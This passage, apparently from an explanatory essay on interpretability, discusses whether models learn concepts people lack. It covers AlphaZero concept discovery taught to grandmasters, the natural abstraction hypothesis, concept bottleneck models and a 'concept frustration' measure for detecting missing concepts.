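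Duede is most skeptical of features that people cannot interpret even in principle, because it is unclear what reason anyone could have for believing in them. The relabelling experiment provides a reason. A network trained only on altered images could classify ordinary ones, so the alterations must have contained information about the classes, whether or not anyone can describe it. But the experiment does not show which part of a network holds that information, or which property of real cats it reflects. It supports the claim that networks use patterns people cannot see, but does little to answer Duede's objection to world-directed claims about individual units.

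He argues, in part, that retraining a network, or even changing a single weight, can alter what every unit does. This is a good reason not to rely on single units, but a weaker reason not to rely on directions that recur across training runs and datasets, as many did in Peng and colleagues' work on SAEs.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* uses an analogy to explain how a component could represent something its designers never thought of. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what people used it for. Similarly, a component may have the function of carrying information about a property if that is how it contributes to the system's purpose. It would then misrepresent the property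 whenever it failed to carry that information. The idea of unnamed representations is therefore coherent, but researchers still need evidence for each one.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Chess is a rare case in which researchers tried to teach people unfamiliar concepts from a model. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people had not, including new connections between familiar ideas and entirely new ideas.

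The researchers first looked for layers likely to contain something new. Using 17,184 positions, they compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on grandmasters' games. In two late layers, the activations from its own games spanned more independent directions. The positions themselves spanned fewer directions in AlphaZero's games than in the grandmasters' games, so the difference was not simply due to more varied positions.

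To find individual concepts, the researchers used the search that AlphaZero carries out before each move. The search produces a best line of play and several inferior ones. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations at step *t* of the best line and *z*⁻ₜ those at the same step of an inferior line. The researchers looked for a direction *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Many directions besides the trivial solution *v* = 0 may satisfy these conditions, so the method favours one with few non-zero entries. This direction represents something the best line has more of throughout, such as active pieces. For plans that work by avoiding something, the method reverses the inequality.

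Each concept then had to pass two filters. It had to be teachable, meaning another AI agent improved faster on the relevant positions after seeing examples of it. It also had to be novel, meaning its direction contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one example, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but say it is difficult to label such concepts without oversimplifying them.

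Schut and colleagues therefore taught the concepts through examples instead of words. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried further positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching. The researchers call the study preliminary and small-scale. Chance could explain the result, since all four would improve one time in 16 if each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time. Practice could also explain it, since the study compared players with their own earlier performance.

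Even a real improvement might not mean that the players had learned the intended concept, because someone who had only learned to distrust the obvious attack would also find the queen move. Testing players on similar-looking positions where the attack is correct would show which of the two they had learned. The grandmasters' comments did suggest that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

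The researchers note that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They suggest that people, unlike AlphaZero, develop fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can use known concepts in unfamiliar ways than that it has concepts containing no human ideas.

### Do capable learners converge on the same categories?

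The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, predicts that features that match no human concept should be uncommon in capable models. It holds that the world can be summarised in certain natural ways, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries. For example, a box of gas contains countless molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on distant things. Any capable learner that had to predict those effects would have reason to discover temperature and pressure.

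AlphaZero is also some of the best evidence for this view. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. SciNet likewise arrived at constants that physicists use. However, such studies look for concepts people already have, so they can find matches but cannot show how much of a model matches no human concept.

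The invisible image patterns are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. Several kinds of network learned similar patterns that no person can see, which shows that models can converge with one another without converging with people. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that sorting small photographs into ten classes is a narrow task, and that a learner with broader goals would have less use for such patterns. This is plausible, but it does not explain the novel directions in AlphaZero, which was a strong learner, though chess is also a narrow domain.

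The evidence suggests that models often learn human concepts without being taught them, especially when a few quantities govern the system being modelled. However, we cannot assume that every useful feature will match a human concept.

### Staying within human concepts or adding to them

One response is to restrict a model to human concepts and accept the loss of accuracy. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, calculate this loss for a simplified yes-or-no task in which all quantities follow normal distributions. The best possible accuracy using only the known concepts is

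1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(*S* ÷ (*U* + *σ*²)),

where *S* is the variation in the answer that the known concepts can predict, *U* is the variation due to unknown concepts that they cannot predict, and *σ*² is random noise. Without noise, accuracy is 83% if *S* is three times *U*, 75% if they are equal and 67% if *U* is three times *S*. The price of restriction therefore depends mostly on how complete the list of concepts is.

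Users don't have to learn new concepts under this approach. They only need to show that they understand how the model applies familiar ones, for example by predicting how its answer will change when someone edits a picture. But the model must actually be restricted to those concepts. If its concept scores are leaky, meaning they carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, the model can still use patterns that have no name.

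*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words when existing ones don't fit a model's concepts. It treats interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. The paper demonstrates one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes them more varied.

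Both words concern properties that people already understood, so the demonstrations show that a new word can help people control a model, but not that it can teach them a machine's concept. Someone who had learned such a concept should be able to apply the word to new cases, including cases chosen to distinguish the concept from the nearest familiar idea. People who had learned it separately should also agree on how to apply it. Being able to repeat a definition would be much weaker evidence.

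SAEs could supply candidates for new words. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Their argument fits the evidence from earlier sections. A simple rule can detect words that begin with *b*, and a detector trained on labelled examples is usually better than an SAE feature. But a feature that fails to match "begins with *b*" may still reveal a pattern nobody thought to look for.

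The discovery is only a hypothesis until someone tests it without the SAE. A person could study the feature's examples, describe what they have in common, and use that description to sort new cases without seeing the activations. If their sorting agrees with the feature, they have understood when it is active. If their sorting also predicts the outcome they care about, they have learned something about the world. Duede says researchers too often take this last step for granted.

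### Measuring a conflict between concepts

Parisini and colleagues propose a way to detect that an important concept is missing. Their example is a person who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a traveller who goes deeper into a round Earth gets closer to both poles. Without the missing concept, depth, the person can't explain why both distances shrink.

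They call this concept frustration. To measure it, they train a concept bottleneck model on the known concepts and an SAE on the same activations. They then calculate the similarity between directions, giving more weight to differences that affect the answer of an ordinary classifier when it is close to undecided. Let *Z* be the similarity between two known concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to an SAE feature. The three are frustrated if

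sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂).

For instance, suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.6 and each has a similarity of −0.5 to depth. The product of their similarities to depth is +0.25, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the concepts are frustrated. A pair's frustration is the largest such product, ignoring its sign, among the SAE features that conflict with it. Here it would be 0.25 if no other conflicting feature gave a larger product.

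In 600 artificial datasets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate when unknown concepts conflicted with known ones than when the unknown concepts reinforced them. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the conflict had not simply made the task harder.

Parisini and colleagues also tested the measure on two tasks with real data. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and the intensity of sentiment as the hidden one. The other was to tell gulls from terns in the CUB photographs. In both, frustration between the two known concepts fell when they added the hidden concept to the model. The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each task from ten overlapping splits of the data. The researchers also chose the hidden concepts themselves, so the experiments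 show that the measure can respond to a known gap, but not that it can lead people to an unknown concept.

Frustration can occur without a logical contradiction, as when three quantities are all negatively correlated with one another. The measure may also miss an important concept that is unrelated to the known ones. On a disc-shaped flat Earth, for instance, depth would be unrelated to the distances to the poles but could still matter for finding buried treasure.

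If adding the missing concept to a model reduced frustration, this would show that the model had changed, but not that anyone had understood the concept. People who understood depth could correctly predict which journeys would bring a traveller closer to both poles, even for places that were not in the data.
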